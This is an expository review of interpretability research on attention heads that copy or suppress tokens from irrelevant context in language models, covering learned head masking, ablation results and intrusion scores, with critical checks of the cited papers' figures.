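The standard errors are about 1.5 points. Removing late heads clearly helped GPT-J, probably helped GPT-2 XL and had no measurable effect on GPT-NeoX. Removing GPT-J's late MLPs raised its accuracy with false labels by only 0.6 points.

The experimenters next looked for individual heads in GPT-J that attend to the labels of similar examples. For a new item *x* and examples *i* with labels *yᵢ*, they scored each head by:

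PM = Σ (attention to yᵢ, same class as x) − 1 ÷ (L − 1) · Σ (attention to yᵢ, other classes)

L is the number of possible labels. With equal numbers of examples per class, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the labels scores zero. A head scores highly if, at "beet", it attends to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale".

They ranked the heads on a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals and removed the top five, about 1% of the heads in GPT-J. Across the 14 real datasets, removing these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false labels. Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy with false labels. Based on the averages in the table, removing all of GPT-J's late heads closed about 40% of the gap, so removing just the top five was nearly as effective.

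Halawi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy with correct examples as small. Removing all the late heads, a much larger change, lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 1.1 points. Removing the five heads helped less when only half the labels were false. It closed an average of 15.1% of the gap, and it widened the gap on SICK, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

Halawi and colleagues named the five heads false induction heads. On the toy dataset, these heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04.

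In 2023, induction heads were the leading explanation of how models learn from worked examples, but Feucht and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yin and Steinhardt that gives the main role to function-vector heads, whose outputs convey which task the examples demonstrate. The heads in GPT-J don't fit the strict rule that an induction head repeats an exact sequence. "Tomato" and "beet" are different tokens, so a head that connects them must be matching a category.

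### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Feucht and colleagues separated heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy whole words or names, which they call concept induction heads. Their test begins with a random sequence followed by a word such as "waxwing", then repeats the sequence and the first token of the word. In a second prompt, they replaced the first half with different random tokens, so there was nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the first prompt, at the position just before the repeated "w", and patched it into the second:

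concept-copying score = P("ax" with the patch) − P("ax" without it)

A head that copies only the next token would help to predict "w". If its output at that position also helps to predict "ax" one step later, the head may be carrying the whole word. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,024 names. For the token-copying score, they used random tokens instead of a word and measured the effect on the first one.

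In all four models tested, few heads ranked near the top for both token copying and concept copying, and the two scores did not correlate. When about to copy "windowpane", token-copying heads attended to the next token to be copied, while concept-copying heads attended to the word's last token, where models tend to gather its meaning.

The experimenters then disabled each group of heads by replacing its outputs with their averages over unrelated text. Without the token-copying heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but its translation was unaffected. Disabling the concept-copying heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but not on exact copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words when either group was disabled, because it could copy them by either route. Two other models behaved similarly, but disabling the token-copying heads in Pythia-6.9B gave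 less clear results.

When the experimenters disabled 32 token-copying heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it had been asked to repeat, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression with the same meaning. In another experiment, they took the outputs of 80 concept-copying heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian. They patched these outputs into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese, and Llama-2-7B answered with the Chinese word for "child".

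None of these prompts tested distraction, but concept-copying heads could help explain why irrelevant text also promotes associated words that are not in the prompt, such as "Berlin" in the question about Nigeria's capital.

### Heads that push copied tokens down

Some heads lower the scores of tokens already in the text. Olsson and colleagues noticed heads in their larger models that found the matching place in a repeated sequence but reduced the logit of the token there. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what one such head does in GPT-2 Small. Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

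1. Components in earlier layers predict that "love" will come next, because it has already appeared.
2. The head's query reflects this prediction, and the head attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The head's weights support this account. For 95.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, a query representing a prediction of the token matched that same token best. For 84.7% of tokens, when the head attended to the token, that token was among the ten whose logits it lowered most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except these two operations, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text.

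Copy suppression is an example of components working against each other, but it does not confirm the filter on false claims that Kukreja, Sah and colleagues proposed. The head in GPT-2 Small responds to a prediction that a token will repeat, whether or not the repetition would be true or relevant. It can also lower the score of a correct answer. In one test sentence, John and Mary go to a store and Mary hands some milk to someone, so the next word should be "John". Three other heads copy "John" to the output, and the suppression head lowers that word's score.

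This also complicates attempts to remove copying. When McDougall and colleagues disabled those three heads, the suppression heads lowered "John" less because there was less copying to suppress. Two suppression heads accounted for 39% of the model's compensation for the disabled heads.

### Copying without a cue

Niu and colleagues present contextual entrainment as a novel phenomenon partly because a random word such as "Promotion" gives an induction head no cue to match. They add that sequence copying depends little on meaning, whereas entrainment is stronger for false statements than for true ones.

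The distinction from induction is better supported than the claim of novelty. Olsson and colleagues had already described induction heads as a subset of copying heads, and had found basic copying heads in one-layer models, where ordinary induction is impossible. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* describes related 2023 work by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads in order from the weakest copier to the strongest. Total copying capacity fell almost steadily from the first removals, which suggests that nearly all heads copy to some degree.

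*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) had also named the behaviour, two years before Niu and colleagues. It proposed that one head combined induction with "parroting", a general tendency to promote tokens because they have appeared before. Niu and colleagues then systematically measured the effect in larger models and across kinds of context.

The argument from meaning is weaker, because induction heads are not limited to exact repetition. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that also helped translate between English, French and German. Niu and colleagues measured the stronger effect of false statements in the model's final output, so that effect could also arise in other components.

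The 2023 account explains how one head could do both. The head's attention score for an earlier position *p* has a part *mₚ* that depends on a matching cue and a part *rₚ* that reflects how likely that token is to repeat in general. The head adds the parts before converting scores into weights:

αₚ = exp(mₚ + rₚ) ÷ Σₖ exp(mₖ + rₖ)

If a token gets 5% of a head's attention without a cue, a cue that adds 3 to the token's attention score raises its share to about 51%. Without the cue, the head still copies the token, but only about a tenth as strongly.

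Kukreja and colleagues tested for this kind of remainder by removing the cue. They began with prompts of the form A B … A, in which the second A is a cue to predict B, and changed the first A to another token:

A B … A becomes C B … A

In the changed prompt, B stays in the same place and the final token is the same, but the token before B no longer matches the final token. The experimenters compared each head's direct logit attribution to B before and after the change. In each of five models, they tested ten copying heads, selected for writing the identity of the tokens they read from irrelevant text. For comparison, they also tested heads selected by prefix matching on repeated random sequences.

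The copying heads kept 7–26% of their attribution to B, while the induction heads kept −1% to 4%. Most of the copying heads' contribution to B therefore depended on the cue, but some of it did not. Kukreja and colleagues call the remaining part "parroting", and treat induction and parroting as behaviours that can occur in the same head rather than as separate groups of heads.

The percentages do not show which heads parrot most. An induction head whose attribution fell from 10 to 0.3 would keep 3%, and a copying head that fell from 1 to 0.2 would keep 20%, but the induction head would still contribute more to B without the cue. Kukreja and colleagues give the same caution about comparing absolute amounts. The figures are also medians without error ranges, and direct logit attribution is not a causal test.

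Two other studies found that text can influence an answer through heads that are not induction heads. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) studied code models that carry over the unfinished state of a neighbouring function. In three models, a head's contribution to this effect was almost uncorrelated with its induction score (0.13, 0.04 and −0.01). *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied "opinion heads", which respond when a prompt suggests an answer, in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Only seven of the model's 1,024 heads met both criteria for induction, and none of those seven was among the ten most important opinion heads.

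These results do not show that these heads are parroting heads. The opinion heads showed no copying on repeated random tokens, but that test contained no opinions. A low induction score rules out induction as the explanation of how a head works, but does not establish another explanation.

If one head performs both induction and parroting, switching it off removes useful copying along with the unwanted kind. Researchers looking for the heads that cause distraction therefore have to measure what else the model loses when those heads are switched off.

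## Searching for the responsible heads by switching heads off

Switching heads off one at a time can miss heads that work together or substitute for each other. Testing every combination is impossible, because the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B can form 2¹⁰²⁴ sets, or about 10³⁰⁸. Three studies of contextual entrainment therefore use gradient descent, the procedure used to train the models, to search for a set whose removal reduces the effect. This method is called learned masking. Niu and colleagues named the heads it finds entrainment heads.

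### One trainable switch per head

Each head *i* gets a switch *mᵢ*. Here a value of 1 always means that the head is off:

output of head *i* = (1 − mᵢ) · hᵢ

Zheng and Shi also use 1 to mark a head that is switched off, while Liu and Chu use 0. In Niu and colleagues' formula, a 1 keeps the head on, but their penalty on the number of 1s makes sense only if a 1 means the head is off.

Gradient descent works by making small changes, and a switch that is either on or off has no small changes to make. The search gets around this as follows:

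1. Each head has a trainable number *lᵢ*. The model's own weights stay fixed.
2. At each training step, the program adds random noise *gᵢ* to this number and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1: sᵢ = σ((lᵢ + gᵢ) ÷ τ). Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), and a lower temperature τ pushes the values closer to 0 or 1.
3. If *sᵢ* is above one half, *mᵢ* is 1 and the head is off. Otherwise *mᵢ* is 0. The model then runs with these switches.
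4. Rounding has no useful slope, so the program uses the slope of *sᵢ* to decide how to change *lᵢ*. This shortcut is the straight-through gradient.

The noise is the difference between two random draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is why the method is called Gumbel-sigmoid sampling. With this noise, each head is off with probability exactly σ(*lᵢ*), so a head with *lᵢ* = 0 is off half the time and a head with *lᵢ* = 3 is off about 95% of the time, and the search tries each head in many different combinations.

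Niu and colleagues adapted this procedure from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), which uses it to reduce a network to the parts needed for one task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), learning masks produced much smaller working sub-networks than ranking the parts by an attribution score.

To find entrainment heads, Niu and colleagues minimised this loss:

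loss = ℓ(distractor) − ℓ(correct) + λ · (1 ÷ N) · Σᵢ σ(lᵢ)

The first two terms are the margin with its sign reversed, so a larger margin gives a lower loss. The last term is the expected share of the *N* heads that are off, multiplied by a weight λ. It discourages the search from switching off heads that make little difference.

### Removing 36 heads for country capitals

Niu and colleagues ran a separate search for each of their 15 relations in Llama-3.1-8B. It selected 36 heads for country capitals, or 3.5% of the total, and between 30 and 110 heads across all relations. On test prompts about capitals, the averages were:

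| | Heads on, no context | Heads on, distractor | Heads off, no context | Heads off, distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token's logit | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Distractor's logit | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Margin | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Distractor's mean rank | 1,756.7 | 37.5 | 1,707.3 | 1,289.6 |

The context raised the distractor's logit by 4.24 with the heads on but by only 0.14 with them off, so entrainment almost disappeared. In one prompt, which asked for Nigeria's capital after a false statement about Germany's, switching off the heads moved "Berlin" from second to 53rd place and "Moscow" from fourth to 68th.

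The relation contains only 24 countries, so the test prompts probably combine countries that the search had already used in other pairs. The correct token had a mean rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, so Llama-3.1-8B was already giving the right answer with the distractor in the prompt. The test therefore shows that removing the heads changes the logits, but not that it corrects mistakes.

### Why the margin ends up larger than it began

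The distractor cut the margin by 3.07, from 10.76 to 7.69. Removing the heads then raised it by 5.51, to 13.20, a margin recovery of 179%. If the intervention had only undone the distractor's effect, the margin would have returned to about 10.76.

Part of the excess is harmless, because the statement about another capital had also raised the correct token's logit by 1.17, as related statements often do. An ideal intervention would keep this increase and return only the distractor to its original logit, giving a margin of 20.68 − 8.75 = 11.93. The actual margin was 1.27 higher, because removing the heads put the distractor 0.74 below its original logit and raised the correct token by a further 0.53.

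The loss function encourages this overshoot because it keeps falling as the margin grows, even past 10.76. The penalty for switching off heads is also very weak. Niu and colleagues set λ to 1, so switching off one more head adds at most 1 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.001, to the loss. Switching off a head therefore lowers the loss if doing so raises the margin by more than about 0.001 logits, whether or not that head copies anything. They did apply a stricter standard of 0.1 logits per head when choosing among the saved results of a search.

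The margin after removal was higher than the average margin without context in all 15 relations. The excess ranged from 0.73 for the countries of landmarks to 10.72 for the outside colours of fruit:

| Relation | Heads removed | Margin without context | With distractor | With distractor, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's language | 30 | 6.50 | 6.20 | 8.95 |
| Landmark's country | 59 | 8.95 | 3.93 | 9.68 |
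| Star's constellation | 72 | 5.74 | 1.07 | 8.87 |
| Product's company | 110 | 9.16 | 3.62 | 16.47 |
| Fruit's outside colour | 80 | 3.10 | 2.14 | 13.82 |

The margins without context are averages over all prompts, while the others come from the test prompts, so small differences between them mean little. For fruit colours, the distractor lowered the margin by about one logit, and removing the heads raised it by nearly twelve. Blocking the copying of one colour word can't explain such a large increase, so removing these 80 heads must have had other effects.

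A fairer test of whether the heads cause distraction compares the altered model's margin with and without the distractor. With the 36 capital heads off, adding the distractor raised the margin from 11.62 to 13.20, so the distractor no longer did harm on this measure.

### Side effects of removing the capital heads

Niu and colleagues also tested the model without these 36 heads on prompts with no distractor. The table shows how often the correct answer was the model's top candidate, among its top three and among its top ten, in percent before and after removal:

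| Task | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's headquarters | 71.0 → 63.5 | 83.5 → 90.0 | 88.0 → 90.0 |
| Country's language | 37.0 → 60.3 | 85.7 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| Landmark's country | 72.0 → 54.5 | 89.5 → 91.0 | 95.0 → 91.0 |
| Landmark's continent | 41.5 → 38.5 | 88.5 → 83.0 | 97.0 → 83.0 |
| Product's company | 86.0 → 81.0 | 95.0 → 96.0 | 98.0 → 96.0 |
| Person suited to a task | 67.0 → 53.5 | 78.5 → 80.0 | 80.0 → 80.0 |
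| Star's constellation | 22.3 → 26.0 | 84.7 → 89.3 | 92.3 → 89.3 |
| Fruit's outside colour | 0.0 → 0.0 | 38.0 → 84.0 | 82.0 → 84.0 |
| Spelling correction, 1 example | 58.2 → 54.8 | 73.6 → 72.0 | 78.6 → 76.8 |
| Spelling correction, 5 examples | 87.4 → 86.2 | 99.0 → 98.4 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| Translation, 1 example | 58.4 → 57.0 | 74.4 → 73.0 | 78.4 → 76.8 |
| Translation, 5 examples | 85.4 → 84.8 | 98.6 → 97.2 | 99.6 → 99.4 |
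| Two-digit addition | 95.8 → 97.9 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |

Top-1 accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly on the other seven relations. Niu and colleagues conclude from the top-3 and top-10 results that removing the heads has a negligible to small effect on other abilities.

The top-3 figures for the relations look unreliable because, after removal, they equal the top-10 figures in all 15. That would mean the correct answer never ranked between fourth and tenth, though before removal it sometimes did in 13 of the 15 relations. One set of figures may have replaced the other by mistake, so the apparent rise from 38% to 84% for fruit colours is weak evidence of an improvement.

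Niu and colleagues give little weight to top-1 accuracy because some questions have several good answers. For example, the dataset accepts only "red" for the colour of apples, although "green" is also reasonable. But a landmark is normally in only one country, so having several good answers doesn't explain the fall in landmark accuracy from 72.0% to 54.5%. Average top-1 accuracy over the 15 relations barely changed (56.0% to 55.0%), but only because the large gain for languages offset losses elsewhere.

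None of these tasks gives the model a passage that states the answer, so they don't show whether the model can still use helpful context when the heads are switched off.

### A loss that limits overshoot

Liu and Chu changed the loss in their study of whole sentences. They compared two average log-probabilities per token, both measured with the context in the prompt. L_c is the value for the context sentence, and L_r is the value for the answer that the model gave when it had no context:

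loss = softplus(L_c − L_r) + α · KL + λ · (expected share of heads off)

The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), has a slope of 0.5 when the two sentences are equally likely and about 0.05 once the model's own answer leads by 3. The reward for suppressing the context sentence therefore fades, but it does not stop at the point where the model prefers its own answer, as Liu and Chu describe. The KL term penalises side effects directly by measuring how much removing the heads changes the model's next-token probabilities on the bare question.

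They trained a separate mask for each of 16 relations in the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. They then built a shared mask for each model from the heads that at least eight of its 16 masks had switched off. This shared mask contained 2–4% of the heads. The table gives averages over the six models, with accuracy in percent and a true statement about another subject as the context:

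| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5 | 60.7 |
| Random, same number as shared | 2.01 | 73.4 | 58.8 |
| Relation-specific | 0.05 | 70.7 | 62.1 |
| Shared | 1.11 | 75.2 | 64.5 |

An entrainment of 2.02 means each token of the context sentence is about 7.5 times as likely with the context as without it, and a value of 1.11 means it is about three times as likely. The relation-specific masks removed nearly all of the average effect. In four of the six models, they removed slightly more than the whole effect, so the sentence was slightly less likely with the context than without it.

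Accuracy recovered much less than one would expect from these figures. The context lowered accuracy by 16.8 percentage points. Relation-specific masks restored 1.4 points (8% of the loss), and shared masks restored 3.8 points (23%).

Comparing accuracy with and without context while the heads are off makes the relation-specific masks look more effective than they are. The gap shrinks from 16.8 points to 8.6, but 6.8 points of that reduction come from lower accuracy on the bare questions and only 1.4 from higher accuracy with the distractor present.

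The averages also hide large differences between models. The context cut base Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 61.5% to 7.8%, which accounts for more than half of the total loss across all six models. The shared mask raised its accuracy only to 9.3%, while masking random heads raised it to 10.4%. In the other five models, the shared masks recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with context rose from 77.7% to 82.2%, close to its 82.8% without context.

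Liu and Chu state that switching off the shared heads reduces entrainment without hurting performance. This is approximately true for the instruction-tuned models, which kept nearly all of their accuracy on bare questions. It isn't true for base Gemma, which lost 8.7 points with the shared heads off and 21.6 with the relation-specific heads off, compared with 4.6 with random heads off. Base Mistral-7B lost 11.9 points even when the heads removed were random. A loss after removing selected heads should therefore be compared with the losses from removing random sets of the same size in the same model.

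The gap between the entrainment and accuracy results may arise because removing the heads prevents many errors but causes almost as many new ones, or because most of the errors don't come from repeating the context sentence. The size of the losses on bare questions supports the first explanation for the relation-specific masks. But that explanation can't fully account for base Gemma, where even the original loss of accuracy is far larger than in the other models with similar entrainment.

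### Testing heads on relations they were not chosen for

Zheng and Shi studied 19 types of relation in four families: associations such as country and capital, attributes such as banana and yellow, parts and wholes such as finger and hand, and categories such as sparrow and bird. They ran the search on each type separately, on each family as a whole, and on all 19 types together.

The penalty in their loss is even weaker than Niu and colleagues'. With λ at 0.025, removing all 1,024 heads would add only 0.025 to the loss. They therefore ranked the heads by their trained numbers *lᵢ* and removed a fixed number of the top-ranked heads. They chose 80, the largest of the four sizes they compared.

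They define recovery for each prompt as the gain in margin from removing the heads, divided by the margin that the distractor had cost. A value of 1 means full recovery. The results for different numbers of heads in Llama-3.1-8B were:

| How the heads were chosen | 20 heads | 40 heads | 80 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search on all relation types together (shared heads) | 0.207 | 0.724 | 1.464 |
| Search on the tested relation type | 0.301 | 0.654 | 1.404 |
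| Search on the tested type's family | 0.204 | 0.551 | 1.306 |
| Heads that the single-type searches found most often | 0.364 | 0.639 | 1.350 |
| Heads that the single-type searches rarely found | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.082 |

Removing 80 random heads gave −0.091, so the gains depend on which heads are removed. Removing 80 heads from the shared set goes well past full recovery, which would probably occur somewhere between 40 and 80 heads.

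The value of 1.464 overstates the typical overshoot, because a prompt where the distractor lowered the margin only slightly can produce a very large ratio. The average gain was 4.90 logits and the average loss was 3.86, which gives a ratio of 1.27. Removing the shared heads also seems to have raised the margin on bare questions. Zheng and Shi report a "clean harm" of −0.99 for these heads and +0.52 for random ones. If harm means a loss of margin on the bare question, removing the shared heads raised that margin by 0.99, close to the 0.86 in the capitals experiment of Niu and colleagues. Subtracting 0.99 from the gain of 4.90 leaves 3.91, almost the same as the 3.86 lost to the distractor. On this reading, the distractor made almost no difference to the altered model's margin, and the excess was a general shift in favour of correct answers.

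Patching the shared heads gave a lower figure than switching them off. On 100 prompts, Zheng and Shi took these heads' outputs at the last position from the run without the distractor and patched them into the run with it. This recovered 60.4% of the lost margin, compared with 6.5% for rarely found heads, by both raising the correct token's logit and lowering the distractor's. Patching gives a better estimate of how much of the distractor's effect passes through these heads at the final position, because it restores their normal outputs instead of deleting them, and because switching them off also changes their outputs at every earlier position.

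Switching off the shared heads had little effect on questions without a distractor. The correct answer was among the top three in 82.9% of cases with all heads on, in 84.1% with the shared heads off, and in 78.5% on average with a relation type's own heads off. Every set contained 80 heads, so the number of heads switched off doesn't explain the difference between the sets.

Removing the heads chosen for capitals was especially harmful, lowering the overall figure to 72.2%. For the constellations of stars, the correct answer was among the top three in 85.6% of cases before removal and 41.7% after. Niu and colleagues report a rise from 84.7% to 89.3% for the same model and relation. They removed 36 heads rather than 80, which may explain part of the difference, and their top-3 figures are doubtful. Still, whether capital heads can be removed without harm depends heavily on which search found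 them.

Zheng and Shi also tested tasks where the model must learn from examples in the prompt. With the shared heads off, the correct answer in spelling correction and translation was still always among the model's top ten predictions. On a harder test with invented mappings, top-1 accuracy stayed at 31.6%, but top-10 accuracy fell from 66.9% to 61.0%. Accuracy fell most with made-up labels, which the model can only get from the prompt.

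### Relation-specific heads or a shared core

Niu and colleagues call entrainment heads "task-specific (or relation-specific)" because each relation produced a different set. Random sampling also changes the result, so the differences between relations need to be compared with the differences between repeated searches on the same relation. Niu and colleagues ran the search for capitals five more times and found between 60 and 96 heads each time, compared with the original 36. Kukreja and colleagues found 29 when they repeated the search.

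The overlap between any two of the five reruns (the heads in both sets divided by the heads in either) ranged from 0.32 to 0.55. Niu and colleagues point out that chance would give only 0.03 to 0.05, so the searches find some of the same heads. But if two searches on the same relation can differ in half or more of their heads, finding different sets for different relations is weak evidence that the relations use separate mechanisms.

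The paper's transfer test is also evidence against the heads being strictly specific to one relation. Removing the 36 capital heads raised the margin in all 14 other relations, by an average of 3.74 logits. Removing each relation's own heads raised it by an average of 7.79, but those sets were larger, with about 60 heads on average. For the largest cities of countries, removing the capital heads raised the margin almost as much as removing the relation's own heads (13.27 and 13.35). For company headquarters, it raised the margin less than half as much (6.81 and 14.68).

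Zheng and Shi found the same gradation when they compared equal numbers of heads. Heads found on the tested relation type raised the margin by 4.72 logits, heads from another type in the same family by 3.16, and heads from a different family by 2.80. More than half of the effect carries over to an unrelated kind of question. Heads from the same family have only a small and uncertain advantage over heads from a different family (0.123 in units of recovery, 95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.236).

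They also found that 75 of the 80 shared heads appeared in at least one of the 19 single-type sets. That figure sounds more impressive than it is. Each single-type search picks 80 of 1,024 heads, so even random picks would include a given head at least once in 19 tries with a probability of 79%:

1 − (1 − 80 ÷ 1,024)¹⁹ ≈ 0.79

Chance would therefore give about 63 of the 80. The average overlap is better evidence, because a single-type set had on average 32.84 heads in common with the shared set, compared with 6.25 expected by chance. This is an overlap of 0.26 on the measure Niu and colleagues used. It is not far below the lowest value between their reruns on a single relation, although the two search procedures differ.

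The pattern also appeared in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, where single-type searches found 79 of the 80 shared heads. In both models, heads again worked best on the relation type used to find them.

Zheng and Shi conclude that a single-type search finds a mixture of shared heads and heads suited to that relation. To test this, they removed the shared heads, the remaining family heads and the remaining single-type heads in different combinations. In a regression, the shared heads accounted for a gain of 2.94 logits, the remaining family heads for 1.01 and the remaining single-type heads for 1.16. Allowing the groups to interact barely improved the fit (R² rose from 0.572 to 0.578), so their effects are roughly additive.

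Liu and Chu's results fit this account. Their shared masks removed about half of the entrainment in models from three families, which would not have happened if the heads were strictly relation-specific. Their relation-specific masks removed almost all of it, so the shared heads explain only part of the effect. A search limited to one relation probably also picks up heads that the model needs to answer that kind of question, which would explain why the resulting masks do more damage.

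The evidence is therefore stronger for a shared core with relation-specific additions than for separate sets of heads. The core's function is less clear. In a prompt such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the word "is" comes before "Tokyo" and also ends the prompt. Induction heads respond to this kind of repetition, so the shared heads may include ordinary induction heads. All three searches choose heads by the effect of removing them, which does not show whether a head was promoting the distractor, weakening the correct answer or doing something else. The entrainment heads may also explain only part of how the distractor affects the answer. None of the 36 heads that Niu and colleagues found for capitals is among the 20 highest-ranked intrusion heads of Kukreja and colleagues, though two unrelated sets of these sizes would share fewer than one head on average.

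## Tracing what each head writes when irrelevant text is added

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues examined the outputs of individual heads to find out what each contributes to the answer. They started from a result in the Germany example, where adding "Computers are useful" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. Promotion of "Computers" could not explain this drop, because it can lower the probability of "Berlin" but not its logit.

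They ran five base models on facts from the LRE dataset and on sentences that ask which of two people received something. Before each question they placed either a sentence of about 12 tokens from another domain or a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens. They rejected paragraphs that contained the subject, the answer or words close in meaning to the answer. The table gives the average change in the correct answer's logit, and in its lead over the strongest competing token:

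| Model | Logit, short text | Lead, short text | Logit, long text | Lead, long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

For short texts, the puzzle arises partly from looking only at the correct answer's logit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest competitor's logit fell about four fifths as much, and a drop shared by both doesn't change which one ranks higher. In Qwen2.5-7B, the short text even helped the correct answer. After a long text, however, the correct answer fell relative to its strongest competitor in all five models.

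### From "Computers" to the last position

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) had already traced how two GPT models answer such questions without a distractor. Early MLPs add associated words to the vector at the subject. In GPT-2, for example, the vector at "Iron Man" points toward "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Information about the relation then reaches the last position, and later attention heads use it to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%.

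Kukreja and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text disrupts this process at the start by weakening what the model retrieves about Germany. They measured how much more the MLP outputs at a subject point toward words associated with that subject than toward words associated with another one. The difference was positive in all five models, and adding irrelevant text left it effectively unchanged. Their word lists leave out the correct answer, so the test covers the model's general associations with Germany rather than "Berlin" in particular.

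The MLPs also add associated words at the irrelevant tokens, by a similar amount. This is expected because each position can read only the text before it. "Computers" comes before the question, so nothing computed at that position can depend on whether computers are relevant.

Copying heads then carry the irrelevant words to the last position. When the experimenters kept the attention weights fixed but swapped in the value of a different token, the heads' output shifted toward that token in all five models, which confirms that these heads write the identity of the token they read. Some of this copying persisted when A B … A was changed to C B … A, which removed the repeated cue. A head can also copy several words at once, in proportion to its attention to each. For two to seven of the ten copying heads in each model, a mixture of the words in these proportions predicted the output better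 than a mixture with the attention weights shuffled among the words. But the mixture was only weakly aligned with the output (cosine similarities of 0.03 to 0.25), so these heads write much more than the words themselves.

Copying explains why the irrelevant text raises the logit of "Computers" but not why it lowers the logit of the correct answer, "Berlin". When the experimenters stopped eight copying heads from reading the irrelevant text, the correct answer's logit rose by 0.105 in Pythia-6.9B and changed by at most 0.011 in the other four models.

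Other heads in the middle layers find answers in helpful context. Kukreja and colleagues call them relational readers because they respond to phrases such as "capital of" and to words of the expected type, such as city names. They gave 19–27% of their attention to a correct answer in a matching phrase and about 1% to unrelated text. The low figure is partly a result of selection, since the experimenters chose these heads partly because they responded weakly to irrelevant text. It still shows that such heads exist, and that the answer can lose support even though they give little attention to the distractor.

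### Restoring the outputs of the middle layers

The experimenters next kept the irrelevant text in the prompt but replaced the last-position output of every attention head in the middle third of the layers with that head's output from the bare question. They report that this recovered 41–90% of the loss in the correct answer's logit in four of the models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the short text had caused no loss, and the estimated recovery with the long text was −6%, with a confidence interval from −56% to 17%.

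Stopping the same heads from directly reading the irrelevant text raised the logit by at most 0.17, so most of the change in their outputs must have come from altered vectors at other positions. The question's tokens come after the irrelevant text and can attend to it, so they can pass on its influence when the last position attends to them.

Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, found an indirect route of this kind in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. They added five irrelevant images to questions about a single picture, then blocked attention to the irrelevant images in layers 9 to 17. Blocking attention from the answer position corrected 3% of the errors these images had caused. Blocking it from all text tokens corrected 47%, but made 5% of the previously correct answers wrong.

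Restoring the middle layers requires a run on the bare question and also removes much of the benefit of helpful context. Kukreja and colleagues report losing 45–87% of this benefit, although their figure for Qwen2.5-7B is 33%. They therefore looked for a smaller set of heads.

### The intrusion score

To find these heads, they compared each head's behaviour on a question with and without irrelevant text, and computed:

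score = average of a · max(0, D_bare − D_irrelevant)

The average covers equal numbers of short and long texts, and the factors are:

- **a** is the share of the head's attention at the last position that goes to the irrelevant text. A head that ignores this text scores close to zero however much its output changes.
- **D** is the head's direct logit attribution to the correct answer, measured once on the bare question and once with the irrelevant text. The difference is positive if the head supports the answer less when the text is present.
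- **max(0, …)** counts losses of support and ignores gains.

If a head gives 40% of its attention to the irrelevant text and its support for "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.2, it scores 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 on that prompt. If it gave the text only 2% of its attention, it would score 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 for the same fall.

A high score shows only that a head read the text and lost support on the same prompts, not that reading the text caused the loss. The score also ignores gains, which inflates it for heads whose support varies a lot. For example, a head whose support falls by 0.3 on half the prompts and rises by 0.3 on the other half does no harm on average, but it would still score 0.06 if 40% of its attention were on the text.

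The intrusion heads are the twenty highest-scoring heads in each model. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of them are in the last third of the layers. To test their effect, the experimenters replaced their outputs at the last position with those from the question alone. This recovered 18–24% of the lost logit in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and 32–58% in Pythia-6.9B. In GPT-2 XL, it recovered 93% after short texts and 32% after long ones. Replacing the outputs of twenty random heads recovered less than 5% in these four models. The intrusion heads therefore account for part of the effect, but at least three quarters of the lost logit remained in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were again inconsistent.

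### Where the lost support comes from

A head's output is a sum over the positions it reads, so researchers can measure how much each position contributes to the head's support for a token. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used this method on factual questions without distractors and found that a model combines several partial signals into its answer. For a question about Germany's capital, heads that read "Germany" would support words such as "Rhine" and "Berlin", while heads that read "capital" would support cities in general. "Berlin" would get the most support because both groups of heads support it.

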